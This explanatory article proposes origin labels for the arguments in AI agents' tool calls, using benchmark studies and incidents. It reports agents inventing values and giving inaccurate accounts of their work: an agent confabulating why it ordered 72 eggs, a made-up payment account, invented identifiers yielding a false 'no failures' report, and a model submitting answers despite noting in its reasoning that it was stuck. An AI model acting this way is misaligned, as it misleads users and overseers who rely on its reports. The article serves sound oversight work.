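# Recording which values in an AI agent's tool calls came from the user and which the model filled in

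## What a tool call contains and what an ordinary log leaves out

An AI agent is a language model that does tasks by running software, such as booking a courier, editing a file or paying a bill. It does this through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a named piece of software with given values. Each named value, such as the recipient of a payment, is an argument. Users often leave out some arguments, and the model fills them in by looking them up, working them out, copying a default or making them up. An ordinary log records the final values but not their origins, so someone who later finds a wrong value has no direct way to learn where it came from.

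*AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026), an article on the news site Futurism, describes a case from November 2026. It relies on the account of Matt Smith, of the investment firm Rebellionaire, who posted screenshots of an exchange with his shopping agent after 72 eggs arrived at his house. The agent had put four cartons of 18 eggs in a cart, and Smith had checked the cart out. When he demanded an explanation, the agent replied, "I can't find any note explaining why I chose 4." It then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in a photo of his shopping list, but the list had no such line. No record explained the number 4, and the agent's later explanation was a guess that Smith could reject only because he knew what was on the list.

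### How a tool call works

Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works* explains that the model writes a structured request, other software carries it out, and the result goes back into the conversation. That other software is mostly the harness, the program around the model that passes it messages, runs its tool calls and keeps the log.

A run begins when the harness sends the model the user's message and a schema for each available tool. The schema describes the tool's arguments, including their types, their defaults and which are required. In Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification of a standard for connecting models to software, the example tool `get_weather` has one required argument, `location`, a string with the description "City name or zip code". To call it, the model writes the tool's name and `"location": "New York"`. The harness runs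 the lookup and gives the model the answer, which is called the tool return. The model may then make more calls before it writes an ordinary reply. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026) notes that a harness can log and replay a call because it is structured rather than free text.

The model receives the tool's schema, the tool returns and the rest of the conversation, but never the tool's code. It writes arguments from that context, as it writes any other text. Even to copy a value, it has to write the value out again. In the protocol specification's shopping basket example, one call creates a basket and returns the identifier `bsk_a1b2c3`. To add an item, the model has to write that identifier as an argument of the next call. Model Context Protocol explains that the protocol treats the identifier as "an ordinary string in a tool result" and then as an ordinary argument.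 Nothing links the two occurrences. A reader who sees both can only assume that the model copied one from the other, though that assumption will usually be right.

The schema does not help much either, because it constrains a value's form but not its source. The specification requires servers to validate their inputs, and its sample error message rejects a departure date in the past, but a made-up phone number with the right number of digits would pass. Required arguments even add some pressure to invent a value, because the call cannot go through with the field empty. A model that lacks the value has to ask, search or write something plausible.

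The protocol does provide for values obtained by asking the user. A server may respond to a call by requesting more input. The client then puts the question to the user and returns the reply in a separate field from the arguments. In the specification's example, the server requests a GitHub username, and the client returns "octocat" under `inputResponses`. A log of that exchange would show that the value was given in answer to a question. Values sent as plain arguments have no such marker.

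### One short request, six arguments

Suppose a user writes to an assistant on Monday, December 7, 2026: "Send the blue lamp to Dana so it arrives by Friday." The assistant has a tool called `ship_parcel`, which books a courier for one parcel. The model looks up Dana in the user's contacts, then calls the tool with six arguments.

| Argument | Value | Where the value came from |
|---|---|---|
| `recipient` | Dana | The user's message |
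| `address_id` | A-4471 | The tool return of the contacts lookup |
| `deliver_by` | 2026-12-11 | "Friday" in the message, which the model turned into a date |
| `service` | express | The model's own choice, in view of the deadline |
| `insured_value` | 0 | The default in the schema |
| `phone` | 555-0134 | Nowhere: neither the message, the contacts entry nor the schema contains it |

"Dana" is a stated value, one that the user gave for that argument in the same or an equivalent form. Any other value is a filled-in value, and some filled-in values deserve much more trust than others. The address identifier has a source that anyone can look up again. "Express" is an inferred value because the model worked it out from something in its context, and another model might have inferred that standard post would arrive in time. The phone number is an invented value, with no traceable source.

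The usual log line for this call looks roughly like this:

```
{"time": "2026-12-07T10:42:08Z", "call_id": "call_7f3",
 "tool": "ship_parcel",
 "arguments": {"recipient": "Dana", "address_id": "A-4471",
   "deliver_by": "2026-12-11", "service": "express",
   "insured_value": 0, "phone": "555-0134"},
 "status": "ok"}
```

All six values look alike in the line, except that the zero has no quotation marks because it is a number. The lamp does not appear in the line because the tool has no parameter for describing the contents.

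A real log line may hold less than this one. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for software logs. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, in the version of April 2026, lists eight fields for a tool call, including the tool's name, an identifier for the call, the arguments and the result. No field records where a value came from. The arguments and the result are opt-in, so a system that follows the defaults would record that `ship_parcel` ran but omit all six values and the user's message. Such content is often sensitive and bulky, so for production systems OpenTelemetry recommends storing it elsewhere under separate access controls, with a reference in the log. OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* now links to a separate repository, where the list of fields may have changed.

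### What a fuller log adds

Some harnesses log far more than a line per call. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes a session log that records the prompts, the model's chain of thought (the working text it writes before it acts), its replies, and every tool call with arguments and results. For the research assistant in *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), each line of the log gives the tool, inputs, time, run and model, along with the files that the call read and wrote and a fingerprint of each file's contents. A reader can therefore trace a file from one step to the next, but the log has no comparable entry for an individual input value.

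Logs generally seem to leave out where an argument came from. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 approaches to logging by whether they record the context of the run, inputs and results, measurements such as time and cost, reasoning, and permissions. Inputs and results are commonly recorded, reasoning and permissions less often. The origin of an argument is not one of the survey's categories. Wang and colleagues conclude that a log can record operations in detail without being as complete about why the agent acted. Watson, one of the systems they review, tries to reconstruct an agent's reasoning afterwards from its inputs and outputs, but they caution that reasoning recovered this way is further from the evidence than anything the agent itself emitted. The egg agent's account of a misread line was also a reconstruction, and it was a poor one.

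With a complete transcript of the lamp example, a reader could find "Dana" in the message, A-4471 in the tool return and the zero in the schema. "Express" might appear in a list of permitted services, but the reader would still have to work out that the deadline made it a sensible choice. The phone number is harder, because showing that it had no source means searching everything in the model's context, including the developer's instructions and any notes from earlier sessions. If the transcript leaves any of that out, a search that finds nothing doesn't prove the model made the number up. A match doesn't prove where a value came from either. Zeros are common, so the model may not have taken this one from the schema.

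Tracing inputs to their sources takes more work in longer runs. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) observe in *AgentTrails* that agent runs are usually kept as chronological logs, which rarely link an input explicitly to the earlier output it depends on. A call may reuse something from many steps back and have nothing to do with the call just before it. When they marked such dependencies by hand in only ten runs, they found 234. Their software can recover some links automatically from recurring identifiers, file names and web addresses. It lists weaker matches separately as candidates, which is sensible because a shared word is poor evidence that one value came from another.

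### What the reader of the log cannot tell

Suppose the courier cannot find the house, calls 555-0134 and reaches a stranger, and the lamp eventually arrives broken. Someone at the company that runs the assistant opens the log.

The log line does not show what the user asked for. The insured value is 0 whether the user declined cover, the model judged the lamp to be cheap, or neither considered insurance and the schema's default applied. "Express" might be the user's instruction or an expense the user never agreed to. Whether the user has grounds for complaint depends on these differences, but the logged values are the same in each case.

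The log also doesn't make clear what the model decided. Of the six arguments, the model used judgement to choose `service`, did a small calculation for `deliver_by`, and made up `phone`. Anyone who wants to improve the assistant needs to know how each value came about, because the remedies differ. For example, telling the model to copy identifiers more carefully won't stop it from inventing phone numbers.

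The log also doesn't show whom to ask about each value. If A-4471 is an old address, whoever maintains the contacts can correct the entry. If there were two Danas and the model picked one, the question goes back to the user. Questions about the zero go to whoever wrote the schema, since that person chose it. Questions about the phone number go to the people who run the agent, who will want to know why it didn't ask the user first. An investigator who has only the log line must try all of these people in turn or ask the agent, which may give a fluent but wrong answer, as Smith's did.

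### Provenance

The missing information is called provenance. W3C's *PROV-DM*, a data model from the consortium that sets standards for the web, defines it as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a piece of data or a thing, which others can use to judge its quality, reliability or trustworthiness. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes three kinds that database researchers distinguish. Where-provenance is the place a value came from, why-provenance is the source records needed to justify it, and how-provenance is the transformations that produced it. The delivery date in the lamp example has all three. Its where-provenance is the word "Friday" in the user's message. Its why-provenance also includes the date of the message, since "Friday" alone doesn't identify a calendar date. Its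 how-provenance is the count forward from Monday, December 7 to December 11. If the date had come out a week late, the source would still be correct and the error would be in the counting.

The W3C model organizes such facts around entities, activities and agents. Entities include the user's message, the contacts entry and the finished argument. Activities, such as the contacts lookup and the model's writing of the call, use entities and generate new ones. Agents are whoever bears responsibility, a much wider sense than in "AI agent". Here they could include the user, the company behind the assistant and whoever wrote the schema, so this part of the model is directly relevant to deciding whom to ask.

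She and her colleagues apply the idea to tool calls by writing a call's arguments as a set of pairs, *a* = {(*p*₁, *v*₁), …, (*p*ₙ, *v*ₙ)}, each joining a parameter *p* to its value *v*. An ordinary log line stores only this set. Provenance also requires the relation DerivedFrom(*p*, *v*, *e*), which holds when the value can be derived from some piece of evidence *e*, such as a phrase in the request or an earlier tool return. An origin label, which many papers call a provenance tag, records where one argument's value came from, and so adds at least a summary of *e* to the log.

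Even with such a term, errors are possible because a source can influence a value without supporting it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of provenance in agents, distinguishes influence from support for this reason. If the contacts lookup had returned a different Dana's number and the model had adapted it, the resulting number would have a source but still be wrong to use. As it is, a provenance record for 555-0134 would list the model's writing of the call as the activity that generated the number and leave the source entity blank.

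## How often agents fill in values nobody gave them

Tzanis and Klontzas (2026), in *System 1 agents*, found at least one invented value, like the phone number in the lamp example, in 5.5% to 19.7% of tool calls, depending on the model. They tested fairly small models on single calls. Research on stronger models has mostly looked at whole tasks with some details removed, where agents tend to guess even when they can ask.

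### Invented values in single calls

Tzanis and Klontzas work on medical imaging, where privacy rules can prevent a hospital from sending patient data to an outside company. They therefore tested nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Each model ran once with reasoning on, writing out working text before answering, and once with reasoning off. The models could choose from 157 tools for imaging and biomedical research. Of the 2,126 requests, 1,645 were complete, 307 needed something no tool could do, and 174 left out a required value. The model received each request with no other instructions and gave one response. Tzanis and Klontzas scored the first call in that response and ran none of the tools.

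Because no tool ran, a value could properly come only from the request or the schema. A program checked the text and numbers in every call and counted a value as invented unless it matched the correct answer for that argument, appeared anywhere in the request or the schema, or followed from the request by a fixed rule such as a unit conversion. An independent review of 200 flagged values showed how often the program was right, and the researchers used the result to calculate a lower and an upper figure for each model. The lower figures range from 5.5% to 19.7%, and the highest upper figure is 27.8%.

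The table also gives the share of the 174 incomplete requests in which each model made up the missing required value.

| Model | Calls with an invented value, reasoning on | Same, reasoning off | Missing required value invented, reasoning on | Same, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 5.5–5.7% | 13.2–18.6% | 0% | 6.9% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B | 8.5–8.8% | 19.7–27.8% | 0% | 19.5% |
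| Qwen3.5-4B | 17.3–17.9% | 16.8–23.7% | 16.1% | 55.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 11.0–11.4% | 13.3–18.8% | 9.2% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 10.0–10.3% | 7.4–10.4% | 17.8% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 13.0–13.4% | 9.6–13.5% | 31.0% | 62.1% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B (lowest level instead of off) | 18.6–19.2% | 10.4–14.7% | 19.0% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 9.6–10.0% | 9.9–13.9% | 10.9% | 48.9% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B | 13.0–13.4% | 15.5–21.8% | 9.2% | 52.3% |

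Reasoning clearly lowered the overall rate in four models and clearly raised it in Muse Glimmer. For the other four, the ranges with and without reasoning overlap. Gemma 4 E4B and Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B had the two lowest rates with reasoning on, but in that mode they made no call at all for 24.3% and 36.5% of the complete requests, respectively.

Models were much better at copying the values a user stated than at leaving other values unset. With reasoning off, Qwen3.5-27B got 97.2% of the stated values right, but at least 7.4% of its calls contained an invented value. The study's main accuracy score ignored values that the request didn't specify, so a call with an invented value could still count as fully correct. A developer who only tests whether an agent passes on the user's values would also miss the invented ones.

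The true rate is probably higher than even the upper figures suggest, because the check misses many invented values. If a request mentions folder 32 and the model picks 32 for a batch size the user never gave, the value passes because the number appears in the request. On the incomplete requests, one model filled the missing argument with something written elsewhere in the request 47 times out of 174, and none of those counted as inventions. The check also skipped true-or-false values and the output folder, so a model could make those up without being caught.

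A high count doesn't necessarily mean a lot of damage, since an invented setting may be sensible. But values that match a schema default pass the check, so if a flagged setting has a default, the agent replaced it with a different value.

The 174 incomplete requests test more directly what a model does when a required value is missing. The worst model invented the value in 62.1% of them. No model behaved correctly in more than 5.7%, but that figure depends on an odd definition of correct behaviour. To get credit, a model had to call the right tool, fill in the stated values and leave the missing argument blank. A model that asked "Which folder should I use?" instead of making a call got no credit, although most users would prefer that question to an incomplete call. The 62.1% figure is stronger evidence because it counts values the model made up. Reasoning did help here, lowering the rate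 of invented values in eight of the nine models, in one case from 56.9% to 9.2%.

All nine models were small enough to run on a single graphics card, so these results may not carry over to the much larger models behind commercial agents. The requests were unusual in that they resembled explicit instructions from researchers. Such requests should leave less to invent than casual ones do, but many of the tools had technical settings that a model could fill in unasked. The models also lacked the developer's instructions that a commercial agent normally follows.

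Even a low rate per call would matter in a run of many calls. If 7.4% of calls contained an invented value and calls were independent, a run of ten would have a 54% chance of containing at least one. This is only a rough guide because real calls aren't independent, and a value invented early may turn up again in every later call.

### Guessing by stronger models

To test stronger models, researchers have mostly taken a clear task, removed something it needs and checked whether the agent asks for it. They count solved tasks rather than invented arguments. A failed task may contain several guesses or none, and a guess may be written into a piece of code and never appear as a separate argument. The results therefore can't be compared directly with the 5.5% to 19.7% figures.

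*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as agents on 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. Annotators put three to five gaps in each task. For example, a question about "quick pit stops" left out how short a stop had to be. Agents had a tool called `ask_human` that supplied a missing detail when they asked a relevant question. A task counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts. Averaged over the two kinds of task, the models solved 75% to 89% with full information but only 4% to 24% when they had to ask for what was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, solving 38% of the database tasks and 12% of the software tasks.

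The benchmark has a separate score for asking, called Ask-F1. Precision *P* is the share of the agent's questions that were relevant, and recall *R* is the share of the gaps that its questions resolved. The score combines them as

Ask-F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

An agent that asks about everything scores poorly. If it resolves 80% of the gaps but only 8% of its questions are relevant, it scores 14.5%. On the database tasks, scores ranged from 18.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex, which resolved 15% of the gaps, to 62.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. On the software tasks, no model resolved half of the gaps.

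Elfeki and colleagues also had a language model classify more than 3,600 failures. For the two GPT models on database tasks, 73% to 93% of tool-use failures came from calling the right tool with the wrong arguments. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, had written in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway, in 45% of its failures classed under "alignment". So a model's reasoning sometimes contains a warning that its final answer omits.

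Annotators chose details that an agent could neither find nor plausibly guess, and a task stayed in the benchmark only if models without the `ask_human` tool solved it at most 5% of the time. This is a good way to test whether agents ask, but it doesn't show how often a guess would be wrong in ordinary work, where the obvious choice is often right.

The harness also makes a difference. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu et al., 2026) ran tasks from the same benchmark in commercial coding agents, which have their own instructions and, in most cases, their own tools for asking questions. With default settings, Codex solved 7% of the tasks and Claude Code 3%. With instructions that pressed them to ask and an extra tool for asking, their best results were 53% and 15%. Codex improved most when told that it must ask or fail the task. Claude Code responded better to a rule that "even implicit answers from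 the codebase are not good enough", which removed its usual reason for not asking. Some of the harnesses strongly discouraged or prevented questions once the agent had started writing code, so guesses made after that point are hard to blame on the model alone.

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, made milder tests by removing one or two details from tasks in three existing benchmarks. They ran agents on each altered task and sorted the 285 they kept by outcome. Agents always failed without the missing detail in 121 tasks, had mixed results in 94, and reliably worked out what was missing in 70. The researchers chose this mix, so it isn't an estimate of how often guesses succeed. But the results show that agents can sometimes fill a gap correctly without asking, and an origin label would need to distinguish that from invention.

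Of the three benchmarks, MCP-Atlas is the closest to the tool calls discussed here because it tests the use of many different tools. Five models solved 87% to 100% of its original tasks but only 39% to 47% of the altered ones. When the agents could ask a simulated user, success rose to between 65% and 78%. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its runs on these tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash asked in half of its runs and never asked on software tasks. Pu and colleagues also found that replacing a detail with a vague phrase could be worse than deleting it. Agents told to use "the file" often assumed they knew which one, whereas a missing detail was sometimes easier to notice.

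None of these studies gives a rate for the strongest agents in ordinary use. Estimating one requires knowing how often real requests lack a needed value and how often the model then makes it up. If one request in ten lacked a required value and the model invented it in 27.6% of those cases, as Qwen3.5-27B did with reasoning off, about 2.8% of all requests would lead to an invented required value. The one in ten is an assumption, and the estimate excludes optional settings that a model adds when no required value is missing.

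### Which values agents make up

Identifiers are a particular problem because a model can easily produce one that looks right. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) reports a test with Qwen3-32B and tools for analysing factory data, in which the model invented 43% of the identifiers over 72 calls. In one case during development, a user wanted to see quality problems at a bonding station. The model queried the database with an identifier that didn't exist. The query returned no rows instead of an error message that might have prompted a second look, and the model reported that the station had no failures.

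*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tested nine models on 224 tasks in copies of services such as Slack and Google Calendar. In 147 of the tasks, the agent had to look up identifiers that the request didn't give. Wrong arguments appeared in 43.3% of the runs, ranging from 24.1% for the best model to 80.9% for the worst. That figure combines invented identifiers, names, times and web addresses with ordinary mistakes such as badly formatted dates, so the share of runs with invented values must be lower. When something went wrong, agents that looked up the correct value tended to score better than those that didn't.

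For addresses and account details, the evidence consists more of incidents than of rates. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment *Project Vend*, an agent called Claudius ran a small shop and took payments through Venmo. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. That kind of error is easy to trace once a customer complains, but a made-up account in a payment call could pass as an ordinary recipient unless someone checked it against a list of known accounts. Ferreira reported in *New hack exploits AI hallucinations to trick agents into running malicious code* (2026) that attackers can also exploit web addresses that models make up to get agents to run malicious code. A wrong postal or email address can be as hard to detect as a wrong payment account, since it can be valid and belong to somebody else.

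File paths were among the most commonly invented values in Tzanis and Klontzas's study, even though the count excluded the output folder. When Pu and colleagues removed details such as a file's location or which database to use from requests, the five models they tested solved between 35% and 49% of the affected MCP-Atlas tasks. An invented path will often fail because no such file exists. A path to a real but wrong file is more troublesome, since the call succeeds and the analysis continues with the wrong data.

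Invented settings are less noticeable. These include the number of training rounds for a model, a threshold in a search or an option that changes how a tool works, and they made up much of what Tzanis and Klontzas found. In software, they also include credentials. DAPLab's *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026), from a group at Columbia University, describes an agent that built a summary button for a journal app. The agent used a placeholder for the key to an outside service instead of asking for the real one. The call failed, and the user saw a stock sentence about having had a good day instead of a summary. Anyone who reads the code can recognise a placeholder like this, but they can't tell from a plausible number of training rounds that the agent made it up.

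Agents can also make up the argument itself, using a name that isn't in the tool's schema. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) lists this and calls to nonexistent tools among the most frequently reported failures. The measured rates are low, however. Three of the nine models Tzanis and Klontzas tested used undeclared argument names, in 1.3% to 3.6% of their calls, and none called a nonexistent tool.

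Alam, Ahad and colleagues, in *HALLPERM*, tested a more dangerous case, in which a model supplies an argument that isn't in the tool's schema. They gave 16 models tools whose servers would accept such hidden arguments, including one that deletes files. They then made requests that only those arguments could satisfy. Models supplied a risky hidden argument in 0.78% of 768 tests, and the eight proprietary models never did. The count covers only the risky names on the researchers' list, so it excludes cases where a model guessed a different name. An instruction to use nothing outside the schema lowered the rate from 0.93% to 0.60%, but with so few cases that difference means little. Unlike most invented values, undeclared names are easy for software to catch by comparing the call with the schema.

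### Why agents invent values

One proposed cause is that a required field pushes a model to write something. The high rates on incomplete requests fit this explanation, but Tzanis and Klontzas didn't test it directly by running the same requests with the argument required and then optional. Required fields can't be the whole cause, because models also added settings that nobody had given when the request contained every required value. Many of these inventions must have gone into optional arguments.

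Another explanation, from Elfeki and colleagues, is that developers train models to complete tasks and please users but don't penalise them for confidently solving the wrong problem. Many benchmarks have the same flaw, since an agent that guesses correctly gets the same score as one that asks. To test whether a different reward would help, Elfeki's team trained the model Qwen3 32B. It earned 0.3 points for each question that addressed a real gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of each task it earned up to one more point, depending on the share of gaps it had found.

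After training on 120 tasks, the model asked better questions and solved more of the 30 tasks held back for testing. Training on database tasks also improved its results on software tasks, and vice versa. This is good evidence that training can reduce guessing, but it doesn't establish that rewards for completed tasks caused the guessing. Testing that would require training two otherwise identical models with different rewards and comparing how often each guessed.

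Instructions have a smaller and less predictable effect. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was waiting to answer questions and that it should not guess. Over 300 runs, its questions rose from 186 to 266, but the average share of the work it completed rose only from 62.6% to 64.9%. When they described the user as a busy executive instead, the model asked 124 questions and completed 56.0%. The much larger gain for Codex in Trinh and colleagues' tests came on tasks that an agent could hardly solve without asking, so asking more questions helps most when the agent can't find the missing detail itself.

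Researchers have tested vague schemas more, though mostly by measuring their effect on whole tasks. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) removed the descriptions of arguments from tool documentation and kept the rest. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 64.9% to 63.1%, while that of the open-weight Qwen2.5 72B fell from 62.0% to 54.9%. The stronger model may have been better at inferring from an argument's name what belonged there. That helps with an argument called `city`, but a model can't work out the right customer number from an argument's name.

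Pysklo and colleagues ran a similar comparison in the opposite direction, giving their agents almost no documentation at first and then a full description of the service. Every category of error became less common, including wrong arguments. For the file service Box, the average score rose by 19.0 points on tasks that used a feature newer than most of the models' training data, and by 3.4 points on other Box tasks. Documentation seems to help most when a model can't rely on what it already knows. It may help less with the factory identifiers, because the model already had access to the right data and vocabulary. However, its tools accepted any text as an identifier, so the schema didn't limit the model to identifiers that existed.

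Agents also struggle to recover from a wrong value. Xiong and colleagues planted errors partway through tasks. Empty arguments lowered success by 5.3 points in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 but only 0.2 points in the 72-billion-parameter version. Wrong values lowered it by 13.6 points in the smaller model and 13.0 in the larger. An empty argument tends to cause a visible error, but a wrong value can return a normal-looking result, which the agents often treated as correct.

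## Choosing the labels

The simplest way to record origins would be to mark every argument "user" or "model". In the lamp example, where the user wrote "Send the blue lamp to Dana so it arrives by Friday", only the recipient is easy to mark. The user said "Friday" but the model wrote 2026-12-11, so one person might mark `deliver_by` "user" and another "model". The address identifier, the service, the insured value and the phone number would all be marked "model", so a reader couldn't use the marks to tell the made-up phone number from the address, which came from the user's contacts.

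*ToolLIFT* (2026) instead divides arguments into those that take a value from the user's query or other fixed context and those that refer to the output of an earlier call. This helps with planning because it shows which calls have to run first, and it would separate the address identifier from the rest. But it doesn't distinguish the user's words from other fixed context. Both categories also require a value to have a source, so the phone number fits neither.

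### Slots in older dialogue systems

Researchers building earlier booking assistants had a similar problem. Their systems filled slots, such as a restaurant's name or a taxi's destination, which correspond closely to arguments. *TripPy* (Heck, van Niekerk and colleagues, 2020) gives each slot one of five marks at every turn. `span` means the value is in the user's message, `inform` means the user is referring to something the system offered, and `refer` means the value is already in another slot. `dontcare` means any value will do, and `none` means the slot takes no value in this turn. If the system suggests a restaurant and the user accepts it and asks for a taxi there, the restaurant's name gets `inform` and the taxi's destination gets `refer`.

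TripPy copied each value from wherever its mark pointed, so the mark and the value always matched, even when both were wrong. An AI agent writes the value itself, so its label can be wrong when the value is right. TripPy also had no mark for values it had worked out, and it recorded no source for true-or-false slots.

*MultiWOZ 2.2* (Zang, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) corrected a collection of more than 10,000 such dialogues. In each dialogue, one crowd worker played the user, and another played the assistant and recorded the slot values. Zang and colleagues found values with no basis in the preceding conversation in 3,128 turns. In one dialogue, the user asked only for a hospital's address, but the record also named a department, apparently because the worker had seen it in a database result. When a value came from another slot, Zang and colleagues recorded which one.

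### Seven labels

The lamp example needs six labels, and agents that keep notes between sessions need one more.

| Label | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `stated` | The user gave this value for this argument in this form | Dana |
| `reformatted` | The user gave the value for this argument in a form that a fixed rule can convert | "Friday", in a message sent on Monday, December 7, written as 2026-12-11 |
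| `tool_return` | An earlier tool return supplied the value | A-4471 |
| `memory` | A stored profile or notes from earlier sessions supplied the value | A saved home address |
| `default` | The schema gives this value as the default, and nothing in the conversation called for another | An insured value of 0 |
| `inferred` | The model worked the value out from its context, and a careful reader could have chosen differently | Express |
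| `invented` | The value has no traceable source | 555-0134 |

The first two labels divide up stated values, and the other five cover filled-in values.

The hardest labels to tell apart are `reformatted` and `inferred`. A useful test is whether the user's words, together with plain facts such as the date of the message, leave only one possible value. If a user asks for an alarm at "5 in the afternoon", the only possible value is 17:00, so the label should be `reformatted`. In one of the dialogues that Zang and colleagues corrected, a user wanted a restaurant table on "Thursday at 5:00". An assistant that wrote 17:00 would probably be right, but it would be relying on when people usually eat dinner, so the label should be `inferred`.

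*EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, includes instructions for spotting fabricated values. Under these instructions, an agent may turn "Chicago O'Hare" into the airport code ORD and "Miami" into MIA. That is reasonable if the aim is only to catch fabrications, but an origin label should distinguish the two cases. O'Hare is a single airport, while Miami is a city, and a traveller might be happy to land at another airport nearby. MIA should therefore be labelled `inferred`, even though it is usually what the traveller wants.

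Even when the arithmetic is certain, the model can be choosing what to calculate. She and colleagues give the example of an agent that derives a payment of $1,700 from two months of rent owed at $850 a month. The user didn't give an amount to pay, and the model decided that the payment should cover both months, so `inferred` fits better than `reformatted`.

Some arguments are supposed to contain new text. She et al. separate "derivable" arguments, such as the recipient of an email, from "generative" ones, such as its body, and check the origin only of the derivable ones. But a body written by the model can still contain a wrong date or account number. A practical rule is to leave the wording unlabelled but label any names, numbers and dates in it that someone might act on.

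### Two published sets

*SAP* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses five tags to produce practice dialogues for training models. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts values into five "derivation paths" to study how well a judge, a second model that checks arguments, handles each kind. The table shows where the seven labels would fall in each scheme.

| Label | Nearest tag in Tian and colleagues | Path in Ma and colleagues |
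|---|---|---|
| `stated` | Initial state, newly created or previous user message | Visible, or history-only if the judge's copy omits it |
| `reformatted` | The same three, with no mark for the conversion | Format, or no-source if the matching rules can't convert it |
| `tool_return` | Previous output, or initial state for a lookup in the same turn | Visible or history-only |
| `memory` | Initial state | Usually no-source |
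| `default` | None | Default, unless the same text appears in the conversation |
| `inferred` | Newly created | Usually no-source |
| `invented` | Newly created | Usually no-source |

To produce a dialogue, Tian and colleagues' software plans the tool calls, fills in and tests the arguments, and only then writes the user's messages to match. Its labels show where each value came from. "Initial state" means that the value existed in the simulated environment before the conversation began. "Previous output" and "previous user message" refer to earlier turns. "Newly created" means that the value first appears in the current turn, and the software includes it in the user's message. "Fallback" marks a value used because the planned source was unusable.

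These tags draw the wrong distinctions in the lamp example. "Dana" would be tagged as initial state because the contact already existed, and so would A-4471, because that tag also covers a lookup made in the same turn. "Express" would be tagged as newly created, and the software would then write a user message asking for express delivery. It would do the same with a made-up phone number. This makes sense for training examples, where every value should have a source, but it means the tags can't mark a value the user never gave.

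The scheme also has no tag for a schema default, and only required arguments need tags, so an optional insured value could go untagged. When Tian and colleagues tried different models as planners, Qwen3.5-Plus recorded failed sources under names it had made up, including "default" and "user_intent". They regard this as poor compliance with the scheme. It may also show that the scheme lacks a needed category.

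The fallback tag keeps the name of the source that failed, which is worth copying. In one example, a search found no usable recipient for a message, so the planner took the user identifier USR005 from the initial state instead. An agent's log could label such a value with its actual source and note the failed search.

Ma and colleagues assign their paths by matching text, and a value takes the first path that fits. A value is visible if it appears in the part of the conversation the judge receives, and history-only if it appears only in the full history. The format path covers values that match after one simple change, such as reading two expressions as the same calendar date. The default path covers values that match the schema's default or a "don't care" value named in the argument's description. All other values are no-source.

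In the lamp example, "Dana" and A-4471 would be visible. The zero would take the default path, unless a zero stood alone somewhere in the conversation, in which case it would be visible. "Express" and the phone number would be no-source, and the delivery date probably would be too, because "Friday" has to be converted to a calendar date. The no-source category would then include a good conversion, a reasonable choice and an invention. In one of the benchmarks that Ma and colleagues used, no-source values included 462 correct ones and 747 wrong ones, so the category can't serve as a warning by itself.

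A value's path can change even when its origin doesn't. In a car rental example, the identifier 657356933 came from a search result of 8,560 characters. The judge received only the first 1,000, and the identifier appeared after that, so it counted as history-only. With a longer excerpt it would have been visible, although the agent would have taken it from the same place. The distinction between visible and history-only matters when choosing what to show a judge, but a permanent record of origins shouldn't depend on it.

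### Origin, transformation and approval

Even the seven labels mix different kinds of information. `tool_return` and `memory` name a value's source, while `reformatted` and `inferred` describe what the model did with the source. If the contacts entry had listed Dana's number as 5550134 and the model had added a hyphen, both `tool_return` and `reformatted` would apply.

Ma and colleagues' definition separates a value's source from its transformation more clearly than their list of paths does. They describe a value *v* by a source *e* and a transformation *t*, where *t*(*e*) = *v*. The transformation can copy the source, change its format or infer something new from it. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) also records the two separately, with a set of sources for each argument and a label for whether the value is verbatim, derived or generated. A set is useful because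 one value can depend on several sources, as "express" depends on both the user's deadline and the services the courier offers.

Separate entries also make errors easier to find. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, a user asked for an alarm at "5 in the afternoon" and the model set it for 15:00. If the log stores the user's phrase next to the value, a reader can see the mistake at once, which wouldn't be possible from the label `reformatted` alone.

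Four possible sources (the user, a tool return, memory and the schema) and three transformations give 12 combinations, or 13 with invented values. Few people would apply 13 labels consistently. The seven labels are a workable short form if they come with two rules. First, `reformatted` applies only to the user's own words, so the hyphenated phone number would get `tool_return`. Second, every `inferred` value needs a note of what the model inferred it from.

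Approval should be recorded separately from the label. Suppose the assistant had shown the user a form with all six values before booking, and the user had clicked "Confirm". The user would have approved express delivery and would have less reason to complain about the price. But the click wouldn't give the phone number a source, because the user may not know Dana's number or may have checked only the address. The number should keep the label `invented`, with a note that the user confirmed it. If the user had instead typed a different number into the form, the new number would be `stated`.

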